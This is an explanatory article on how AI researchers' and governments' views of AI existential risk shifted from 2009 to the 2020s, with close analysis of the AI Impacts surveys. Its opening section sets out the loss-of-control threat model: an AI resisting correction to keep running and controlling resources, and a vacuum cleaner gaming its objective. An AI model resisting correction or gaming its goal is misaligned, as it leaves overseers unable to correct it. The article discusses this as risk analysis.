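# How expert and government positions on AI existential risk have changed

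## What counts as a position on existential risk, and where opinion stood before 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all raised versions of it in the twentieth century, while most AI research aimed to make systems more capable. Since about 2009, researchers have debated the risk in panels, surveys and open letters, and governments have had to decide how seriously to take it. Both have changed their positions, unevenly and with some reversals.

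Most versions of existential risk from AI involve loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain it. The two ideas are distinct, because a system could escape its operators' control and do only local damage, and people could deliberately use a fully obedient system to cause a catastrophe.

The argument that advanced AI could end in catastrophe starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Designers give a system a written objective, which tends to leave out things that people care about. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own bin and has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps the dirt and cleans it up over and over. An owner can switch off a vacuum cleaner, but might not be able to stop a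 superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Such a system could meet its objective in ways that its makers never thought of. It might also successfully resist correction, because almost any objective is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls resources. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the danger to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying such a system. The argument does not depend on malice, and the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the end of humanity as a side effect. Many versions add recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Older texts call a fast run of this an "intelligence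 explosion".

### Four claims that often travel together

Someone who "takes AI risk seriously" may hold any of four separate beliefs:

- An AI catastrophe is possible.
- It is likely enough to justify doing something now.
- It is near.
- AI development should slow down.

How probable a risk must be to justify action depends on how drastic the action is. Russell and colleagues were asking for a modest amount of research, so a "non-negligible" probability was enough. They compared the spending to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Justifying a halt to a whole industry requires a much higher probability.

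A person can also support acting now without believing that the danger is close. The World Economic Forum essay was written by two people who thought human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. They still wanted research to begin because they thought the research and coordination would take several decades, as with climate change.

Calls to slow AI development take two forms. A pause halts some defined kind of development, for a time or until a condition is met. Pacing deliberately limits how fast capabilities grow in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), without a general halt. A person can think catastrophe is likely and near and still oppose either, for instance because they expect a rival country to carry on.

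A dispute in 2016 shows how people confuse these claims. In March, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a survey sent to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asking only when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results under a headline to the effect that experts do not think superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the survey had asked about dates, not threats. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was publicly worried about AI risk, had himself chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni's conclusion required the added premise that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable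 horizon. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the same replies would have supported a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

### What can show a change of view

The best evidence that a group's opinion has changed comes from asking comparable samples the same question, in the same words, at two dates, but such evidence is rare. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, modelled their questions on earlier polls for this reason and hoped that somebody would later repeat the exact questionnaire. A named person's reversal is clearer, because readers can compare the old and new statements, but it is evidence about only one person, and people who change their minds in public attract more notice than people who don't.

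For governments, the evidence is instead binding acts and official texts. A binding act is the stronger commitment because somebody has to obey it, though legislators can vote for the same law for quite different reasons. An official text shows what a government was willing to endorse, but it may not commit the government to anything. For example, AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* records that the state adopted a resolution supporting a list of AI principles, one of which mentions existential risk. The resolution endorses the principles as guiding values but does not require companies to follow them.

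Poll results can change without anyone changing their mind, for instance because the polls sampled different people. Attendees of a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2040. Two years later, attendees of a similar conference gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. The ten-year difference is weak evidence that experts grew more cautious, because the polls had only 21 and 35 respondents and asked different questions. Wording alone can also change answers, which survey researchers call a framing effect. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from the people who don't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI's promises, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey and told them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased".

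The sampling problem also affects government positions. Elections replace the people who write the documents, so a new administration can reverse its predecessor's position in a week even if no official has changed their mind.

### Researchers, from the 2009 panel to the Asilomar principles

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and one question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Some computer scientists therefore took the risk seriously decades ago, although a single poll with three loose categories cannot establish a trend.

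In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them senior researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The panel's chairs played down the parallel. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers were more inclined to complain about their field's slow progress.

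Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group looking at long-term concerns suggested that scientists explain to the public "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn attention to shorter-term problems. The panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion. In the terms above, the panel left the possibility open, judged it unlikely, and supported some inexpensive research anyway. Its interim report is the chairs' summary of a discussion and includes no vote or probabilities, so it is hard to tell how far the members differed. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the roots of that long-running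 Stanford project to the panel.

Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who co-chaired the panel, later described the mood of 2009 in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, as "no high urgency for immediate action", with warnings coming from outside the field and sounding alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, though this was a well-placed witness's impression and nobody had measured the shift. He attributed it mainly to machine perception, which had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying, thanks to neural networks that many researchers had given up on. Decades of methods for planning and reasoning had assumed that a machine could see and hear, and they now had real input to work with. Selman saw no consensus on what to do. A ban on autonomous lethal drones seemed within reach, but limits on the underlying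 technology seemed much harder, and he favoured building safeguards into the systems.

In a one-time survey between November 2012 and May 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in four groups and got 170 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human", and asked for the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. They then asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

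| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean for "on balance bad" | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
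| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The most widely repeated result was the combined probability of the two bad outcomes, 31%, which the paper's abstract rounds to "about one in three". Much of that figure is due to who answered. People from the general-intelligence conferences, who had gathered because they thought human-level AI a sensible goal, supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave the highest figure for catastrophe. They and the philosophy group had attended events that Müller or Bostrom helped to run. Among only the Greek association and the most-cited authors, the mean for existential catastrophe falls to about 7%. That is close to the median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, though a few very high answers can raise a mean without changing the median.

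Belief that the goal is reachable seems a better dividing line than Müller and Bostrom's distinction between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, since by their own account the vast majority of the general-intelligence group did technical work. Still, the lower figures are not trivial. Dafoe and Russell noted that more than half of the most-cited respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.

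Two further limits matter for any later comparison. First, the catastrophe figures assume that human-level AI arrives, and they have no deadline. Such estimates are now informally called P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which also has no agreed time span or definition. Second, the check for non-response bias was weak. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had ignored the survey, got three more replies, and compared only their predicted dates for human-level AI.

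In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), calls for more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or a slowdown, whereas the institute's 2023 letter called for a pause. More than 8,000 people signed the 2015 letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in neural networks, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

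At least eight members of the 2009 panel signed too, including both chairs. The letter cites the panel as a motivation and calls for the sort of research it had already recommended, so these signatures shouldn't be counted as changes of mind. Etzioni, who had sat on the panel, also signed, and a year later he was running the survey meant to reassure people. The signatures do show broad support for treating safety as a proper research subject.

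Even so, many prominent researchers were impatient with the topic. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared working on evil AI with working on overpopulation on Mars. In the fuller version of the remark, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, "but that's just so far away" that there was no productive way to work on it now. He was more worried about the jobs that machines would take. Russell and others disputed his step from the risk being distant to there being nothing useful to do about it now. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng, who had served on the 2009 panel, repeated the comparison in March 2016 and had no objection to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

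Etzioni objected on different grounds, arguing that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). On this view, a machine can be very good at solving problems without acting on its own account, so the date of superintelligence hardly matters. But autonomy is a design choice, and the objection holds only as long as developers keep choosing not to build autonomous machines.

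Existential risk entered a widely signed text with the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute had gathered researchers and company leaders at Asilomar to agree on principles for AI, and it kept only the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Under principle 21, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively. Another principle calls for developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, but none calls for anyone to slow down.

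The 90% threshold favoured wording that people with different beliefs could share. Someone who thinks the expected impact of existential risk is close to zero can honestly sign principle 21. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed the principles, made a similar point about number 19, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He agreed with it as a scientist but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI was coming "very soon", and called that worry a distraction from job loss and terrorism. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles in the early count, but nobody asked how many of them read the list as Weld did.

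### The White House in 2016

The US government made its first full statement on the question at the end of the Obama administration, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the report after five public workshops and 161 written submissions. Most of the report covers self-driving cars, jobs, fairness and research funding, but two pages deal with general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

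Those pages plainly describe the dangers of an intelligence explosion, in which people might lose control of their destiny "at best" and be "extinct at worst". They note that the scenario has long been a subject of science fiction and that some industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. They conclude that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It was prudent to give the possibility some attention, but "these concerns should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

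The report's reason is that the right policies for the near and medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified. It says those policies are to address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This reasoning works as long as every measure being considered is useful in both cases. But a pause makes sense only if the fears are at least partly right, so the argument depends on there being plenty of time.

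The council thought it was. The cover letter called AI of human breadth "very unlikely" within 20 years, and the report put general AI at least decades away, citing a consensus of private-sector experts. This is in some tension with a survey cited in a later chapter, in which Müller and Bostrom found that half of their respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, four years after the cover letter's 20-year period ends. The chapter calls such predictions highly uncertain and leaves out the survey's figures for harm. It also recommends that the government watch for milestones and says that repeated surveys of experts are useful for measuring changes in judgment, so the council at least expected that its estimate might need revising.

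People on opposite sides of the argument liked the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had warned about superintelligence for years, welcomed the report's support for long-term research and called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Etzioni, replying to Dafoe and Russell that November, said the report had partly eased concern about how the media had presented Bostrom's work.

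## The AI Impacts surveys of researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. Its series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, is the closest thing to a direct measure of how researchers' opinions have changed. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. They know the technology well, but most do not specialise in its risks or in forecasting.

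### The rounds

In 2016 and 2022 the team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

| Round | Where the invited researchers had published | Contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half of authors) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
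| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |

Almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those in both earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported the results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title in a peer-reviewed journal. To check whether the new venues had changed the answers, they compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, with the sample as a whole and found very similar opinions.

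Grace's team ran a fourth round in 2024. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) still described the results as "coming soon". The newest figures in the series are therefore from October 2023, about eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and don't measure what researchers think in late 2026.

### What respondents said about the worst outcomes

In every round, the team has asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The team defines the term as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Müller and Bostrom had used a similar format to ask about a less capable machine.

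*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that researchers in the first round gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. The median was also 5% in 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

"Extremely bad" is vague, so in 2022 the team began asking directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It wrote different versions of the question and assigned each respondent one of them at random. The results for 2023 were:

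| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

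Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Opinion varied widely. One in ten respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 25% chance. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a quarter had put the chance at zero.

Many researchers expected AI to turn out well but also saw a real chance of catastrophe. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

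The researchers' most common worry was false information, such as deepfakes, rather than extinction. Asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any problem. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This is compatible with the median estimate of 5%, since a researcher can believe a risk is real and still think the public misunderstands it.

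### How one sample gives both 5% and 16%

The first direct question has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and reports of the survey often quote one or the other as what researchers think. A small invented sample shows how both can be right. Suppose ten researchers answer

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 77%.

The median is 5%, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5%. The ten answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. Four of the ten (40%) gave 10% or more, a little below the 47% in the real sample.

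The two highest answers account for 117 of the 160 points. If the most worried researcher had said 17% instead of 77%, the mean would fall to 10% and the median would not change. The median would also stay the same if the two people who said zero had said 4%. It shows where the middle of the group stands, regardless of how extreme the answers at either end are. The mean is the expected answer from a respondent picked at random, and a worried minority can raise it a lot.

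Journalists have sometimes confused the median with the mean. Inverse described the medians of the 2016 round as what researchers said "on average", and IFLScience called the 5% median of 2023 a "mean prediction", though the mean was about three times as high. Treating either figure as a consensus is a more serious mistake, since in the invented sample only two people out of ten believe 5% and nobody believes 16%.

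### Human-level AI moved closer and the median stayed put

The series shows its largest change in the expected date of high-level machine intelligence.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
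| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The date by which respondents forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly fourteen months before the 2023 survey. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change.

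Across the surveys, researchers have come to expect the danger sooner, but their estimates of how likely it is have changed very little. These results are compatible because the question about outcomes tells respondents to assume that the machines will exist and sets no deadline. A researcher who moves the date from 2060 to 2047 expects any danger to arrive 13 years sooner but need not change the answer about harm.

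Risk estimates did not rise as expected timelines shortened, although less time should mean more risk if making AI safe takes a certain amount of research. Either few respondents reasoned this way, or something else offset the effect, such as more confidence that the research would succeed. The survey results don't show which. The question about the next 100 years might have helped, since AI arriving sooner leaves more time for things to go wrong within the century, but the team asked it only in 2023.

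The median can also stay flat when people change their minds, because respondents like round numbers and many of them choose 5%. It stays at 5% as long as less than half the sample answers below that and less than half above it. Between 2022 and 2023 the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, but the median did not change. Answers to the direct questions suggest that this was not a real fall in concern. The mean for the first wording was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and for the wording about control it was 20.5% and then 19.4%. The 2022 figures come from only 149 and 162 people, so a modest change in either direction is possible.

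Each round also samples different people. In 2022 AI Impacts re-invited everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, or a similar survey run by another team in 2019, to compare the same people's answers over time. However, comparing the headline figures means comparing one year's conference authors with another's, in a field whose membership changes quickly.

The shift in dates also calls for caution. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, only one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, they gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks. The general milestone moved 13 years while its parts moved one, which is odd and suggests that respondents were reacting to a general impression of rapid progress more than adding up forecasts for particular tasks. Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey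 forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates also depend on the analysts' judgement. Respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose a curve to fit to each person's answers and a way to combine the curves.

### Safety research and the speed of progress

Opinion changed most clearly on how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which the team defined as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. In 2016, 49% of respondents said society should prioritise it "more" or "much more" than it already did. That share rose to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The share who said "much more" rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022.

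If anything, this understates the change, because respondents were comparing the amount of safety research they wanted with the current amount. Safety research grew over those years, so someone who wanted "more" in 2023 wanted a larger total than someone who gave the same answer in 2016. On the other hand, the question's definition of safety research covers much besides existential risk. Research on long-term existential risks was one of four examples, and another was making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, so a researcher who thinks extinction impossible could still want more safety research.

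Respondents also read Stuart Russell's summary of the problem of badly specified objectives. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They rated it more important and more difficult than respondents had in 2016. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many researchers held a similar view before 2017.

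Support for more research did not carry over into support for a slowdown. In 2023 the team asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

- Much slower: 5%
- Somewhat slower: 30%
- Current speed: 27%
- Somewhat faster: 23%
- Much faster: 16%

Of the respondents, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. "Somewhat slower" was the most popular single answer, but nearly two thirds wanted progress to continue at its current speed or speed up. Respondents were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so many evidently had reasons for not wanting a slower pace other than the worry that a rival would carry on while others slowed down. Faster progress also brings the benefits sooner, and respondents gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes than to extremely bad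 ones.

The question is about what would make people optimistic, not what governments should do. A respondent could prefer somewhat slower progress and still oppose any law that would slow it.

### How the wording changed the answers

Framing effects are large in this series. The team tests for them by giving different versions of a question to random groups, which should hold the same views on average. Any sizeable difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from the wording.

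The largest discrepancy concerns dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would do so for every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time, but the 2023 forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question followed questions about particular jobs. None of these differences obviously explains a gap of about seventy years, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason.

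A smaller change in the question's format also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, and the other half estimated the chance that it would exist within a fixed number of years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

Answers to the extinction questions have been steadier, though they are logically inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the general one. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested two explanations, random noise and the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Noise became less plausible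 in 2023, when the same gap appeared in much larger groups. Naming a mechanism seems to make a catastrophe easier to imagine and so raise respondents' estimates.

Critics have objected to the framing of the whole survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He objected in particular to being asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

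He is right that an answer given under an assumption is easy to misquote. Someone who thinks such machines have a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if they do, believes the risk is 2%, but the survey would record 10%. But the direct questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and their median answers are as high or higher. In reply to a related complaint, Grace said that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

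Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent present harms. Grace answered that people ought to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She has since conceded much of the point about vagueness. Her FAQ lists as a weakness that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for other disasters. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary. Specifying a mechanism might not satisfy van Erven, though, because the one version of the question that mentioned loss of control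 produced the highest numbers.

### Who answered, and who didn't

Only 15% of the researchers the team reached in 2023 took part, which leaves a lot of room for non-response bias. In particular, researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to answer.

A survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how much strong self-selection can affect results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that audience members gave a mean of 50.5% when they answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. They had chosen to spend an evening on the topic. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference from 16.2%, however, because they also answered more than two years later than the AI Impacts respondents, were mostly a different kind of respondent, and picked from ranges of probability.

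Grace's team took several steps to avoid this. It wrote to authors individually and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It offered each respondent $50, after a trial in which paid invitations drew substantially more replies than unpaid ones, and sent at least four reminders. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* recalled that in 2016 too, people saw the extinction question only after starting the survey. Grace considers a 15% response rate respectable for a survey of this size, and a similar survey of AI researchers by a team at University College London got 4%. That comparison is little evidence about bias, because a survey with a higher response rate can still attract an unrepresentative group.

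Better evidence comes from the team's comparison of public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these gaps probably matter little to the result. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave 10%, so including more people from that group would have raised the figures.

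Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would ignore the survey email, as she had. The citation figures support her suspicion, but the evidence is mixed on whether this affected the results. The share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome was nearly the same among people with more than 10,000 citations (56%) as it was overall (58%). Among those with twenty or more years in their field it was 48%, so the median in that group was below 5%. Mitchell also noted that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have ranked the risks differently.

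Grace's strongest reply is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as respondents as a whole. At most, those answers meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about it "a great deal". Researchers with a cause to promote therefore can't be responsible for the median, though they may have raised the mean, since those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

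One survey can't show whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. A table in both versions of the paper makes the contrast look much sharper, with 71% of the people who had thought most about AI risk giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5%. The two figures can't both be right, and it is best not to rely on the first.

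The check on low-interest respondents can detect bias from enthusiasts, but not from determined sceptics who, like Dietterich, refuse to take part. In 2024 the team gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have. Based on this, Grace conceded that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thought that unlikely. If 10% did, all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, then about 53% of the whole population would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of the actual sample. The median would still be 5%. It would drop below 5% if about one in six non-respondents were such a sceptic.

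Another complaint is that most respondents skipped the questions about extinction, since only 149 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the first version and about a quarter of the 2023 sample answered the one about the next 100 years. Grace replies that the team chose those groups at random to keep the survey short. In 2023 about 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, and 97% answered the question about outcomes. She calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone missing had been among the least concerned.

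That settles the matter for 2023 but not for the earlier surveys. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and 559 out of 738 answered the question about outcomes. In 2016 about a quarter of those who agreed to take part never reached that question. If everyone who didn't answer it in 2022 had been less concerned than those who did, the true median would have been the answer about a third of the way up the recorded ones, between zero and 5%. This is a worst case, since people also abandon surveys for reasons unrelated to their views. Still, the claim that the median has been 5% since 2016 rests on weaker data for the earlier surveys than for 2023.

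### The funders

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has put large sums into reducing AI risk, funded the 2023 survey, and the journal version also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts has also received money from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Some researchers suspect that the funders' views influenced the questions.

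Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to paying respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to satisfy the donor. She has also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Funders who care about extinction could still influence which opinions get measured by paying for surveys that ask about it. It is much harder to see how this would affect the answers of 2,778 paid respondents, and the team registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers for others to check.

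### Whether the numbers mean anything

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities, so a respondent who thinks extinction is almost impossible may write "5%" to mean "very unlikely". Some evidence for this comes from a study connected with a forecasting tournament. College graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

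Grace replies that a respondent who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many people gave 10%, 20% or more, and that it is hard to believe they all meant a tiny chance. The arithmetic supports her on rounding. In the invented sample above, replacing the 1 and the 2 with zeros leaves the median unchanged and lowers the mean by 0.3 points. But the lightning result suggests a worse problem, that people may have no stable number in mind and take their cue from the form of the question. Grace responds more tentatively to this. She knows of only one such finding, doubts that the lower answers are more accurate, and notes that AI researchers who have thought longer about the subject do not give lower figures.

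The survey team and its critics mostly share doubts about the respondents' skill as forecasters. Dietterich doubted that respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" and wanted money spent on assessing each risk properly. Grace and colleagues write that experts in a subject often forecast badly, and that the framing effects and the wide spread of answers suggest these forecasts may be inaccurate. In the FAQ, Grace calls the results rough estimates and recommends more dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

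She defends asking anyway, for two reasons. Governments deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already rely on somebody's guess about the future, and she would rather they heard the guesses of people who know the field. She also says that people used to assume, or state outright, that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on researchers' skill at forecasting. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may be estimating it poorly, but the answer is still good evidence that the researcher doesn't rule it out.

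## Surveys that ask experts other questions

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Other teams have let researchers name their own worries, tested their knowledge of the arguments for AI risk, interviewed them at length, or surveyed only people who already work on preventing catastrophes. Across these results, the share of experts who appear to take the danger seriously ranges from 3% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

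### Worries that researchers name themselves

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk.

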